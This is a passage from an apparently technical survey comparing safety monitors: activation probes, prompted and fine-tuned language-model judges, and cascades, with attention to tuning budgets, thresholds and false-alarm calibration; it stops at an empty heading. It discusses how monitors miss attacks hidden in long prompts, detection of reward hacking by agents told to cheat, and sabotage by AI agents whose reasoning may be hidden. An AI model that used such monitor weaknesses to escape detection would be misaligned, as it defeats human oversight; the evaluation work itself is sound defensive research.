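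The evidence for a correction is stronger in the simulations, where every prompt has the same true accuracy, so averaging over prompts loses no accuracy. Two systems each had a true accuracy of about 60%, and they were compared by their best scores on the same 500 items. The first system won 48% of the time with three prompts each, and 94% of the time with 50 prompts against three. With 50 prompts, its score was 4.0 points too high on average, while the second system's was about 1.5 points too high. SIREN's estimates stayed within 0.4 points of the true accuracy. In a similar simulation with 50 prompts, a standard 95% confidence interval around the best score contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval.

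### What does a fresh test set repair?

In the example with ten equal prompts, the chosen prompt would average 80% on 100 new items, so the bias disappears. But the result of a single test is still noisy, with a standard deviation of 4 points on 100 items. Reducing that to 1 point takes 1,600 items. Similarly, Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items removed the average bias but left single estimates of a gain about 6 points off.

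A fresh test set can't improve the choice of prompt. When Hu and Tang selected prompts on 16 items, the winning prompt's real advantage over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. They found better prompts when they selected on more items for question sorting, but not for the mathematical problems.

Testing on new data also doesn't equalise tuning effort. A team that tries 50 prompts may find a better one than a team that tries three, even if both use equally good models. If it does, its lead on the new data will be real. As with trained detectors, the remedy is to give both teams the same number of trials or to plot expected validation performance.

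The result also applies only to the prompt that this run of the tuner found. To learn what another team could expect from the same tuner, a tester has to rerun it on new development data. Xu and colleagues did this with 20 complete reruns for one model on law questions. The resulting prompts averaged 32.4% accuracy on held-out questions.

Finally, the scores may come from a judge. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimiser picks the winning prompt on 24 validation tasks, scored by a judge whose ratings vary from run to run, which adds to the selection bias. Testing the winner on fresh tasks removes that bias, but if the prompt has exploited a quirk of the judge, the same judge will overrate it on those tasks too. Human labels or a second, unrelated judge could expose the problem.

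### When the rival learns from labels

In a fair comparison with a method fine-tuned on labelled data, the builder of the prompted judge can use the same labels to choose the prompt, the worked examples and the threshold.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, partly equalised the tuning effort between prompted and fine-tuned judges. They compared judges on 2,480 pairs of short stories from Reddit, where the correct answer was the story with more upvotes. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose correctly 73% of the time, and the best fine-tuned models reached 78%. The fine-tuned models were trained on 43,827 labelled pairs. For the prompted judges, Fein and colleagues wrote five prompts by hand and chose the best using a sample of the same training pairs. They also tried automatic prompt optimisation, but it produced worse prompts.

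The 5-point gap is too large to be chance with this many pairs. Part of it could still come from the prompts, because Fein and colleagues told the judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. Salinas and colleagues found that explanations lowered agreement, and one of the fine-tuned *LitBench* models did worse, at 72%, when trained to write out its reasoning first. A verdict-only prompt would have been a useful sixth candidate. Worked examples might also have helped, since upvotes reflect one community's tastes, which are easier to show than to describe.

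A fairer test could split 1,000 labelled items the same way for both methods. The fine-tuned rival trains on 800 items and uses the other 200 to choose its settings and threshold. The judge's builder takes worked examples from the same 800 items, scores candidate prompts on the rest of the 800, and sets the threshold on the 200. The threshold needs separate items because the winning prompt probably did better on the items used to choose it than it would on new ones, so a threshold set on those items would produce more false alarms than planned. Both methods are then compared on a separate test set that neither builder has used.

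The number of prompts also needs a cap. Scoring 50 prompts on 700 items takes 35,000 judgements, which would cost about $17 at the rate for Salinas and colleagues' larger judges. With a commercial judge at 5 cents per judgement, the same search would cost $1,750, so a tester has to decide whether to match the number of prompts tried or the money spent.

Fine-tuning and prompt selection may not benefit equally from the same labels. Fine-tuning can use all 43,827 pairs, while choosing among five prompts needs perhaps a few thousand, and labels beyond that hardly change the result. If the fine-tuned model wins only with tens of thousands of labels, a builder who has 200 should probably still use the prompted judge. A tester can find where fine-tuning overtakes prompting by running both methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels.

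## Do activation probes match language-model monitors once cost and tuning are counted?

Several recent studies report that activation probes come close to language-model monitors in accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the compute. The result depends on the size of the monitor and the error rate that matters, and none of these studies gave probes and monitors the same data and tuning.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

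McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes and fine-tuned monitors on about 8,000 synthetic texts. GPT-4o generated pairs of high- and low-stakes situations and wrote messages that people might send in them. The messages covered four languages and several tones. The test data came from six other collections, including medical transcripts, mental-health posts and prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases and balanced the two classes.

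The attention probe had the highest average AUROC of six probe designs on development data, and it averaged 0.916 across the six test sets. It beat every 1-billion-parameter monitor and both the prompted and fine-tuned versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama and the two largest prompted models tended to do better. The best of them, the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama, averaged 0.929.

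By the study's formulas, the attention probe needs 16,384 FLOPs per token and an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs 16 billion, which gives the reported million-fold saving in compute, approximately. The prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor needs about 8.5 million times as much compute as the probe.

The AUROC gap is less certain than these averages suggest. A separate table, on monitors that write out their reasoning, lists the same prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor at 0.970, also labelled as an average over the six test sets. The probe is therefore either 1.3 or 5.4 points behind. The same table lists the prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama at 0.916 instead of 0.877, in which case the probe would tie with it rather than beat it.

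When false alarms must be rare, the best probe does worse than the best language model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the language model caught 55%. Both miss too many to work alone where an alarm blocks a user. The 12-point gap is hard to measure precisely because the smallest test set has only about 43 low-stakes conversations. A single false alarm in that set would exceed the 1% limit.

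### Labels and tuning in the same comparison

The three kinds of method had different budgets.

| Resource | Probe | Fine-tuned monitor | Prompted monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic training texts | about 8,000 | about 8,000 | none |
| Largest model used | 70 billion parameters | 12 billion | 70 billion |
| Tuning | six designs, a search over layers and a grid of settings | a limited search over training settings | four prompts |
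| Extra training on target data | yes, in one experiment | no | no |
| Added FLOPs per token | 16,384 | 2 to 24 billion | 2 to 140 billion |

The extra training gave the probes an advantage in only one experiment. McKenzie and colleagues took probes trained on synthetic texts and trained them further on examples from the dataset they would be tested on. As few as 32 examples helped, and with more the probes overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor. The fine-tuned monitors received no such examples, which the study lists as a limitation, so the experiment can't show that an adapted probe beats an adapted monitor. The average of 0.916 is unaffected because that probe was trained only on synthetic texts.

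Insufficient tuning probably held back the fine-tuned Gemma as well. Its AUROC on the development part of one collection rose from below 0.7 to around 0.9 when the researchers changed how many batches contributed to each parameter update. Even then, it did worse than the smaller Llama on the two test collections that had no development data, which McKenzie and colleagues suspect was due to insufficient tuning. They say a more thorough search might change the ranking. Such a search would have been feasible, since fine-tuning Gemma took about 3 hours on one H100 processor and 20 trials would have taken about 60 GPU-hours.

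The source of the labels favours both trained methods over the prompted ones. GPT-4o produced the training texts and labelled the test texts, so a probe can learn GPT-4o's idea of high stakes from 8,000 examples, while a prompted monitor has only a short instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.960 when it reasoned before answering, slightly below the 0.970 in the same table for the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this may reflect differences in how models interpret "high-stakes" and their own limited effort to optimise the reasoning prompts. Human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but part of a trained method's score may still come from imitating GPT-4o.

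Labels alone do not explain the probe's accuracy, because a classifier trained on word statistics from the same synthetic texts did far worse on the test sets. But the probe shares some of that classifier's weaknesses. It rated a question about leaving by an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, and the rating changed when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

### When probes beat prompting

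Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI got results more favourable to probes on GPT-4o. They tested four tasks: recognising harassment, recognising violence, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and telling GPT-4o's correct answers to factual questions from its incorrect ones. With enough labels, probes beat direct prompting, and their lead was largest on the factual questions.

Some of these probes used as much computation as prompting. Tillman and Mossing's "prompted probing" adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the text and runs the model over both. A linear classifier then uses the last token's activations instead of the model's own answer. This method was the most accurate when labels were scarce, but it needs an additional pass of GPT-4o. An ordinary last-token probe doesn't need that pass and also outperformed prompting on some tasks, but only with more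 labels.

A language-model monitor needs less compute if the question comes only after the conversation, because the model can then process the conversation once for all categories. Checking a 1,000-token conversation for ten categories with 50-token questions takes 1,500 tokens of processing this way. If each category also needs its own introduction before the conversation, the model must process the conversation ten times, which takes more than 10,000 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question last was almost as accurate.

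The probe's large lead on factual questions may partly reflect how the questions were selected. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept the question only if all five were correct or all five were wrong. Whether an answer is correct therefore depends on the question alone. A probe trained on thousands of these pairs can learn which kinds of question GPT-4o usually gets wrong without recognising an error in any particular answer. The prompted model had no comparable record of its mistakes. A text classifier trained on the same questions would show how much this matters.

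Tillman and Mossing acknowledge that their baseline is weak. They put little effort into the prompts and did not let the model reason before answering. They did not compare the probes with a fine-tuned monitor, though they report that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence. Adding labelled examples to the prompt did not help, so the prompted model had no effective way to use the data that improved the probes. They describe training and test sets but no separate validation set, so choosing the layer and other settings may have slightly inflated the probes' scores.

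McKenzie and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement between the studies. First, their probes were trained on synthetic texts and tested on real ones, while Tillman and Mossing trained and tested on similar data. Second, McKenzie's team had optimised their prompts more. The first explanation has good support, because their probes overtook the prompted monitor once they had examples from the target collections. The second has weaker support, because four templates, though more than one, are hardly an extensive search, and the choice of template mattered most for small models.

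More recent evidence also suggests that unfamiliar data is the main difficulty. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes on four models with a classifier that sees only the words. All were trained on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share the same alarming vocabulary. On XSTest the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the word classifier. On OR-Bench, whose prompts were written differently, the probes had 0.669 to 0.840 and the word classifier 0.640. The smallest lead over this simple baseline fell from 15 points to 3, with overlapping error intervals. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but harmful-sounding prompts.

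### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind also had to handle data unlike their training set. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short, but real prompts can be close to a million tokens long and contain a whole code repository. A harmful request may take up one sentence of such a prompt.

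A linear probe that averages its token scores missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. An ordinary attention probe, which weights some tokens more than others, missed 88%. Taking the single highest score instead catches nearly every attack, but one of a million harmless tokens can easily score high by chance, and one probe of this kind flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

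They compared all methods by a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily:

error = (50 × A + 2 × B + 5 × C) / 57

A is the average false positive rate on ordinary short and long prompts, B is the average on harmless questions about security, and C is the average share of attacks missed across five test sets. The paper prints the formula with a weight for each dataset, but its published totals match the formula only if the weights apply to these three averages. For the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, A is 0.5%, B is 16.9% and C is 11.5%, which gives a total of 2.04%.

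| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, short training prompts only | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
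| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, averaged | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

According to the paper's text, one probe outperforms all the language models, but its results table ranks Flash first and Pro second. The table does show that the best probes come within about half a point of Flash and beat Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This saving is smaller than the millionfold saving in McKenzie and colleagues' study, possibly because these probes first pass each token's activations through a small neural network 100 units wide, which alone takes about 100 times as much computation as a simple linear probe.

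### Thousands of probes against nine prompts

Kramár and colleagues tuned the probes far more than the prompts. They trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. They also gave AlphaEvolve, Google's program-search system, an attention probe to improve, and it generated and scored about 2,500 designs. For the language models, they used one detection prompt that colleagues had supplied. They wrote eight alternatives, but none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks.

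That check was not enough to show that the original prompt was best for this comparison. The nine prompts traded false alarms against missed attacks, much as different thresholds do, and the weighted error gives each kind of mistake a fixed weight. Another prompt could therefore have had a lower weighted error without reducing both kinds of mistake. The researchers did tune the probes for this trade-off, setting each probe's threshold to minimise the weighted error on validation data.

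Changing the error weights shows how much adjusting the probes' thresholds helps. Kramár and colleagues also report results in which a missed attack has a weight of 1 instead of 5. After they reset the thresholds, the selected probe had a weighted error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash's answers don't change with the weights, and its error would be about 1.3% by the same formula. It falls from first place to well behind the probe, partly because nobody chose a more cautious prompt for it.

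The extra tuning helped the probes less than its amount would suggest. Choosing the best of 100 seeds instead of a typical one reduced the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 for the median design. Changing the design reduced it by 3.9 points, from 6.4% to 2.5%. AlphaEvolve generated 2,500 candidates but found no better probe than the selected human-designed one. When the seed selection was repeated in simulation, each probe did better about half the time. Anyone who adopts the published design therefore gets most of the benefit without repeating the search.

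Two details may make the probes look better than they are. AlphaEvolve's validation score included some long-prompt data of a kind that the main comparison reserves for testing. The researchers also chose their probe after seeing test results, although they rejected a variant with lower error because its results varied more between seeds. They could have avoided the long-prompt problem by training on long prompts, but that made training 22 times as expensive.

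A probe's error bars show how much the result would change with another 100 seeds, while a language model's show how much it would change with another sample of test prompts. The probe's bars therefore leave out test-set noise, which is not negligible, and neither set covers the choice of prompt. The test set of ordinary long prompts has 812 examples and accounts for 44% of the total weight. Flash raised about six false alarms on it and the selected probe ten. That difference of about four false alarms accounts for more than a third of the 0.6-point gap between the two methods, so the gap is poor evidence that Flash is better.

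### A small encoder against a judge

A detector can also use little compute without reusing the monitored model's activations. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a text encoder with 14 million parameters to recognise reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in how its task is checked. The encoder converts a record of the agent's reasoning, commands and results into 128 numbers, and a linear classifier scores them. They call this classifier a linear probe, but it reads the encoder's activations, not the agent's.

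The records came from Terminal-Wrench, a benchmark that also supplies scores from language-model judges. On the cleaned test data, the encoder had an AUROC of 0.947 and the judge 0.951. At a 5% false-positive rate, the encoder caught 83.0% of hacks and the judge caught 71.3%. The benchmark's best single judge, GPT-5.4, had an AUROC of 0.972, but that figure is for the full data before cleaning.

Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that the encoder costs about 10,000 times less to run than a judge, with a range of 1,000 to 100,000, but they say they did not measure this. They put the cost of reading one record at about one cent for the judge, based on commercial prices, and about a ten-thousandth of a cent for the encoder, based on the electricity a laptop would use. Only the judge's figure includes hardware, staff and profit, so the exact ratio has little meaning, although the encoder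 is certainly far cheaper to run.

The two methods also had unequal access to labels, since the encoder trained on 5,689 labelled records from the benchmark while the judge had only a prompt. This matters more than usual because, according to the benchmark's description, a language model rewrote the agents' messages in the hack records only. Those agents had been told to cheat, and the rewriting removed references to that instruction. A trained encoder could therefore score well by recognising rewritten prose, a cue the judge had no labelled examples to learn from. Rewriting the harmless records in the same way would test this.

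The results without the agents' messages fit that suspicion but don't prove it. When Belenky and colleagues removed this text, the encoder's AUROC fell to 0.621 and it caught 8.5% of hacks at 5% FPR. A new encoder trained on records without the text reached 0.763 and 22.8%. The benchmark's judges, under similar conditions, reached 0.917 and 44.0%. Reasoning is informative about intent, so any detector should lose accuracy without it. But the judges lost much less, which makes them the better choice, despite their cost, for someone who expects agents to hide their reasoning.

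The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) detected sabotage by AI agents better than every text monitor that saw only the agents' actions, at a fraction of the cost. Results from the Terminal-Wrench judges suggest that a monitor that also reads the agents' reasoning would be harder to beat. *Telling FIBS* recommends probes for any deployment of potentially risky models but warns that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

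### Cascades

A probe that misses more attacks than a large monitor can still cut monitoring costs as the first stage of a cascade, because the large monitor then runs on only a small share of the inputs.

The selection has to beat chance. Suppose an operator uses McKenzie and colleagues' best probe and best monitor, each with its threshold set for 1% FPR, and sends a random 10% of conversations to the monitor. The false positive rate stays at 1%, and the true positive rate is

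0.9 × 43% + 0.1 × 55% = 44.2%

Random routing gains 1.2 points using a tenth of the monitor's compute. A cascade that also sends 10% of conversations to the monitor must catch more than 44.2% at the same FPR to show that its selection rule helps.

Choosing which conversations to send to the monitor could work much better than picking them at random. Suppose 500 of 1,000 conversations are high-stakes and the probe catches 215 of them. A random 100 conversations would include about 50 high-stakes ones. The monitor would catch 27 or 28 of those, but the probe would have caught 21 or 22 anyway, so the gain is about six. If all 100 were instead high-stakes conversations that the probe had missed, and the monitor caught 55% of them, the total would rise to 270, or 54%. That is nearly the monitor's own rate for a tenth of the compute. A real cascade would do less well, because conversations the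 probe misses are probably harder than average for the monitor too.

McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade that sent the monitor the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the monitor's scores with the probe's. They report the results as AUROC, which can't be compared with the 44.2% figure. When the monitor was more accurate than the probe, the cascade typically matched the monitor's accuracy with a half to a third of its compute. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, read 40% of conversations, a 2.5-fold saving. The probe's million-fold advantage in compute hardly affects this saving, because the monitor does almost all the computation in a cascade.

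Combining the scores sometimes beat both methods. The probe and a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma did better together than either did alone, even though Gemma was the weaker of the two, so they must have made different mistakes. The cascade with the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama, which also supplied the probe's activations, was no more accurate than the prompted Llama alone. Tillman and Mossing likewise found that combining a prompted probe with GPT-4o's own answer did no better than the better of the two alone. Combining scores seems to help more when the probe and the monitor use different models, though three cases are too few to be sure.

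The median rule suits McKenzie and colleagues' test sets, where about half the conversations are high-stakes and the median score therefore lies near the boundary between the classes. In a service where one message in a thousand is harmful, the median message is harmless, so the rule would send the monitor messages that are clearly harmless. An operator of such a service should instead send it the highest-scoring messages, or those near a threshold chosen for rare harm. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed cascade would look very different from their experiment.

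Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds instead. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one raise an alarm, and Gemini classifies those in between. To set the thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to Gemini, then return prompts to the probe in steps, from whichever end of its score range adds fewer errors per Gemini call saved. If the next 1,000 low-scoring prompts would add two errors and the next 1,000 high-scoring ones would add five, the low-scoring ones go first. This gives the lowest error for each level of spending. An operator whose budget falls between two pairs of thresholds can choose between them at random for each prompt, though an attacker could then resend a prompt until it avoided the stricter pair.

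The best cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, while Flash read about 8% of prompts. Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would give an error of 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%, which is worse than Flash's 2.04%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from using the probe's score to choose which prompts Flash reads. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The 8% figure is uncertain because an appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same cascade. Prompts also vary so much in length that the share of prompts Flash reads may differ widely from the share of the cost.

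Kramár and colleagues computed these cascade results on the test data, so the lowest error they found is probably somewhat too low. Most of the error bars also overlap. The cascade's error bars are calculated as if its error were a weighted average of the probe's and Flash's, which is true of random routing but not of a cascade that beats both. The evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. A cascade can probably match Flash while sending it fewer than one prompt in ten.

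## Must budgets be matched separately on each evaluation axis?

An operator may want a monitor that classifies finished responses accurately, catches harmful ones early and adds little computation. Guan and colleagues tested the same six monitors on all three axes, so readers can check whether budgets matched on one axis are also matched on the others.

The researchers collected 918 responses that Qwen2.5-32B gave to harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Of these responses, 384 were harmful and 534 were safe. Four probes read Qwen2.5-32B's activations, and two text monitors read only the conversation. One text monitor was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they fine-tuned, and the other was the ready-made Qwen3Guard. To measure earliness, they scored a sample of the responses every 32 characters.

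| Monitor | AUROC, whole responses | Harmful responses caught during generation | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses with an alarm during generation | Added FLOPs, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% | 2.27 million |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% | 10,200 |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% | 4.53 million |
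| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% | 9.05 million |
| Fine-tuned monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 6.99 trillion |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 3.42 trillion |

The two text monitors have almost equal AUROC, but during generation Qwen3Guard caught far more harmful responses than the fine-tuned monitor and raised about a third as many false alarms. An operator choosing by AUROC would prefer the fine-tuned monitor to every probe, even though it was the worst of the six monitors at catching harm early. The rolling probe ranks third among the four probes on AUROC, but during generation it had the highest recall of the probes and the fewest false alarms of all six monitors.

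The alarm positions, given as a share of the response's length, cover only the responses that a monitor caught. The attention probe and the fine-tuned monitor have similar positions, 15.4% and 15.8%, even though by those points the probe had flagged about 41% of all harmful responses and the monitor only 29%. The position also doesn't show whether the alarm came before the harmful content. *Run One, Get Two* (2026), a study of lightweight checks during generation, instead measures the delay from the point where unsafe content begins.

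### Why do equal targets give unequal false alarms?

For whole responses, Guan and colleagues set thresholds to target a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% or 5%, then measured the actual FPR on test data with 346 harmful and 483 safe responses.

| Monitor | Target 1%: harmful caught | Target 1%: realised FPR | Target 5%: harmful caught | Target 5%: realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 89.6% | 3.9% | 98.6% | 19.0% |
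| Last-token probe | 73.7% | 2.5% | 95.4% | 10.4% |
| Rolling probe | 92.8% | 6.8% | 96.2% | 12.2% |
| Attention probe | 85.5% | 3.9% | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned monitor | 92.8% | 0.2% | 98.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 96.8% | 5.6% |

At the 1% target, the rolling probe and the fine-tuned monitor both caught 92.8%, but the probe raised 33 false alarms to the monitor's one.

The main problem is the small calibration set, which had only 51 safe responses. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives a typical rule for setting a threshold. For a target false-alarm rate α and m safe texts, the tester computes k = ⌊αm⌋, the largest whole number of false alarms within the target, and sets the threshold so that at most k of the m texts exceed it. With 51 texts, k is 0 for a 1% target and 2 for a 5% target, so a few extreme scores determine the threshold.

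If the safe responses are independent draws from one source, this rule gives an average FPR on new responses of (k + 1)/(m + 1), which is 3/52 or 5.8% for the 5% target. In 95% of calibration sets, the rate would fall between about 1.2% and 13.5%. The rolling probe's 12.2% could therefore be chance, but the mean probe's 19.0% is hard to explain that way. Responses to the same request probably resemble each other, so the 51 responses probably contain less information than 51 independent ones would. All four probes, but neither text monitor, exceeded 10%. An unrepresentative calibration set could cause this pattern, because the probes all read the same activations.

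*IdeaLens* (2026), which detects AI-generated ideas in long texts, sets a threshold only where the calibration data should yield at least 25 false positives. By that standard, a target false positive rate (FPR) of 5% needs 500 safe responses, and a target of 1% needs 2,500. Even with 25 expected false positives, random error is about a fifth of the target. *IdeaLens* also reports the realised FPR on every test, because a threshold that works on one kind of human writing may fail on another.

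Early detection needs its own threshold. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) warns that a threshold with a 1% FPR on 200-token passages can have a very different rate on 20-token passages. If the average score of human text stays the same as passages get shorter, the rate rises because the scores spread out. A monitor that checks a response repeatedly also has more chances to raise a false alarm. With 50 independent checks at 1% each, 39% of safe responses would trigger at least one. Real checks overlap, so the actual figure would be lower, but it would still exceed the 1% budget. Guan and colleagues handled this correctly by calibrating on the highest score each safe response reached, but they had only 28 safe responses to calibrate on.

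### Comparing at the same realised rate

*NormDetect* (2026), a study of machine-written web text, corrected a mismatch in false positives between two detectors. *Fast-DetectGPT* had flagged 21 of 7,521 human documents, 2.8 times its calibrated rate, so *NormDetect* lowered its own detector's threshold until that detector also flagged 21. Its detector then caught 61.2% of machine texts and *Fast-DetectGPT* caught 60.3%, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

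The published figures allow a rough version of this repair for Qwen3Guard and the mean probe. At the 5% target, the probe appears to lead by 1.8 points. An operator could lower the probe's FPR to Qwen3Guard's 5.6% by using the stricter threshold on a random 89% of responses and the looser one on the rest. The probe would then catch 90.6% of harmful responses, compared with 96.8% for Qwen3Guard. A single threshold between the two would probably do somewhat better, so the probe's apparent lead becomes a deficit of up to about 6 points. The problem is visible without any adjustment when the probe is compared with the fine-tuned monitor. At the 5% target, the monitor caught 340 harmful responses with 30 false alarms, while the probe caught 341 with 92.

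Both rates also need intervals. Qwen3Guard's 27 false alarms in 483 responses give a 95% interval of about 3.9% to 8.0%, and the mean probe's 92 give 15.8% to 22.8%. For the difference in recall, the best method is a paired bootstrap, as in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*. It draws source texts with replacement, keeps all texts from the same source together, scores both methods on the same draw and repeats this 2,000 times. For jailbreak responses, the sources would be the original requests. Resetting both thresholds to the same FPR in every draw would also include threshold uncertainty in the interval.

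Matching realised rates requires looking at the test data, so it ranks the methods but doesn't predict what an operator would get. An operator must choose a threshold in advance and would have had the mean probe's 19.0%. A study should therefore report both results.

During generation, the mismatch in false alarms favours Qwen3Guard, which flagged 10 of 172 safe responses (95% interval 3.2–10.4%), while the rolling probe flagged 3 (0.6–5.0%). The intervals overlap. If the probe's threshold were loosened to allow ten false alarms, it might close Qwen3Guard's 3.5-point lead in recall. On whole responses, the mismatch favours the probe, which had about twice Qwen3Guard's FPR, so a correction on one axis can't be carried over to another.

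### What had each monitor learned from?

The four probes and the fine-tuned monitor all trained on 20,000 labelled examples, half of them safe, with 5,000 more for validation. But the mean and last-token probes trained for 200 passes over the data, with the final version chosen by validation score, while the other two probes and the fine-tuned monitor trained for one pass. Guan and colleagues don't describe a search over settings for any of these monitors, so more tuning could change their ranking.

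Giving two detectors the same number of labels may make a comparison fair for judging whole responses but not for early detection. The fine-tuned monitor trained only on complete responses, so a partial response is unfamiliar input. In a further test on another model's responses, it raised an alarm before the response had begun in 61.7% of harmful cases, so it was evidently reacting to the request. The requests in these tests are harmful even when the model refuses them. If the monitor gave high scores to requests alone, its threshold would have to be raised to avoid flagging refusals, and it would then miss harmful content later. The rolling probe also trained only on complete responses, but it scores windows of 16 tokens, which look much the same in partial and complete text. A fairer test would train the fine-tuned monitor on shortened copies of the same 20,000 examples.

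Qwen3Guard was trained on different data, and its developers built this version to score each token as it arrives. *Run One, Get Two* also used it without retraining, because its training data are unavailable. Qwen3Guard's lead can therefore help someone choose between finished products, but it doesn't show that text monitoring is a better method than probing.

Label errors also matter when false alarms are rare. Guan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether responses were harmful, and in a check against human labels it labelled 0.8% of harmful responses as safe. If the same model labelled the monitoring test set, about three of the 483 "safe" responses are harmful, and a 1% false-alarm budget allows fewer than five false alarms on those 483.

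Replaying another model's text through Qwen2.5-32B removes the probes' cost advantage, and it changes their accuracy as well.

| Model that wrote the responses | Measure | Mean probe | Rolling probe | Fine-tuned monitor | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, no replay | AUROC | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AUROC | 0.844 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.978 |
| Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model | AUROC | 0.784 | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.916 |
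| Qwen2.5-32B, no replay | Caught during generation | 90.8% | 91.3% | 57.5% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Caught during generation | 2.4% | 76.9% | 80.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model | Caught during generation | 31.1% | 58.7% | 44.3% | 59.9% |

The mean probe had the highest AUROC of the probes on the host's own responses but almost stopped working as an early detector on responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the reasoning model's responses, the fine-tuned monitor overtook Qwen3Guard on AUROC. The probes also had access to that model's hidden reasoning, while the text monitors saw only the visible conversation. The probes still didn't come out ahead, perhaps because their training data had no such reasoning.

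### What does early detection cost?

The FLOPs in the first table cover one pass over each response, but early detection requires repeated checks. If a monitor rereads everything from the start at each of n evenly spaced checks, it processes L(n + 1)/2 tokens for a response of L tokens. A 400-token response with a check every 8 tokens (about 32 characters) has 50 checks, so the monitor reads 10,200 tokens, 25.5 times as many as in one pass. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives the same result for conversations, where the number of tokens read grows with the square of the number of messages.

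Less frequent checks save computation but delay alarms. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares its streaming model with an ordinary version that rereads the whole response so far every 32 tokens. On a 400-token response, that would mean reading about seven times as many tokens as in one pass. The streaming model doesn't reread earlier text, so checking more often hardly changes its computation. The fine-tuned monitor could also avoid most of the extra work if it stored the results of processing earlier tokens.

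The last-token probe loses most of its compute advantage over the rolling probe when it runs 50 times instead of once. Each check takes 10,240 FLOPs, so 50 checks take about 512,000. The rolling probe scores each token once in either case, so the ratio of its compute to the last-token probe's falls from about 440 to about nine.

Delay depends on how the operator schedules the checks. *SentGuard* (2026), a monitor that checks responses in chunks, takes 36 milliseconds per call. One call at the end adds 36 milliseconds, but pausing generation after each of 16 chunks adds 576. If the checks run while generation continues and a buffer holds back unchecked text, the added delay is again 36 milliseconds. The monitor makes 16 calls whether or not generation pauses, so matching on computation would miss the difference in delay.

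Adapting a method to unfamiliar data takes labelled examples, as it did for Shen and colleagues' classifier and McKenzie and colleagues' probes. Even a detector that needs no training may need a new threshold, and under the *IdeaLens* rule, setting a 1% threshold takes 2,500 human-written texts from each new domain. A tester should give every method the same labelled texts from the new domain, or none, and report whether each method used them for training or only to set its threshold.

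### One configuration or one for each axis?

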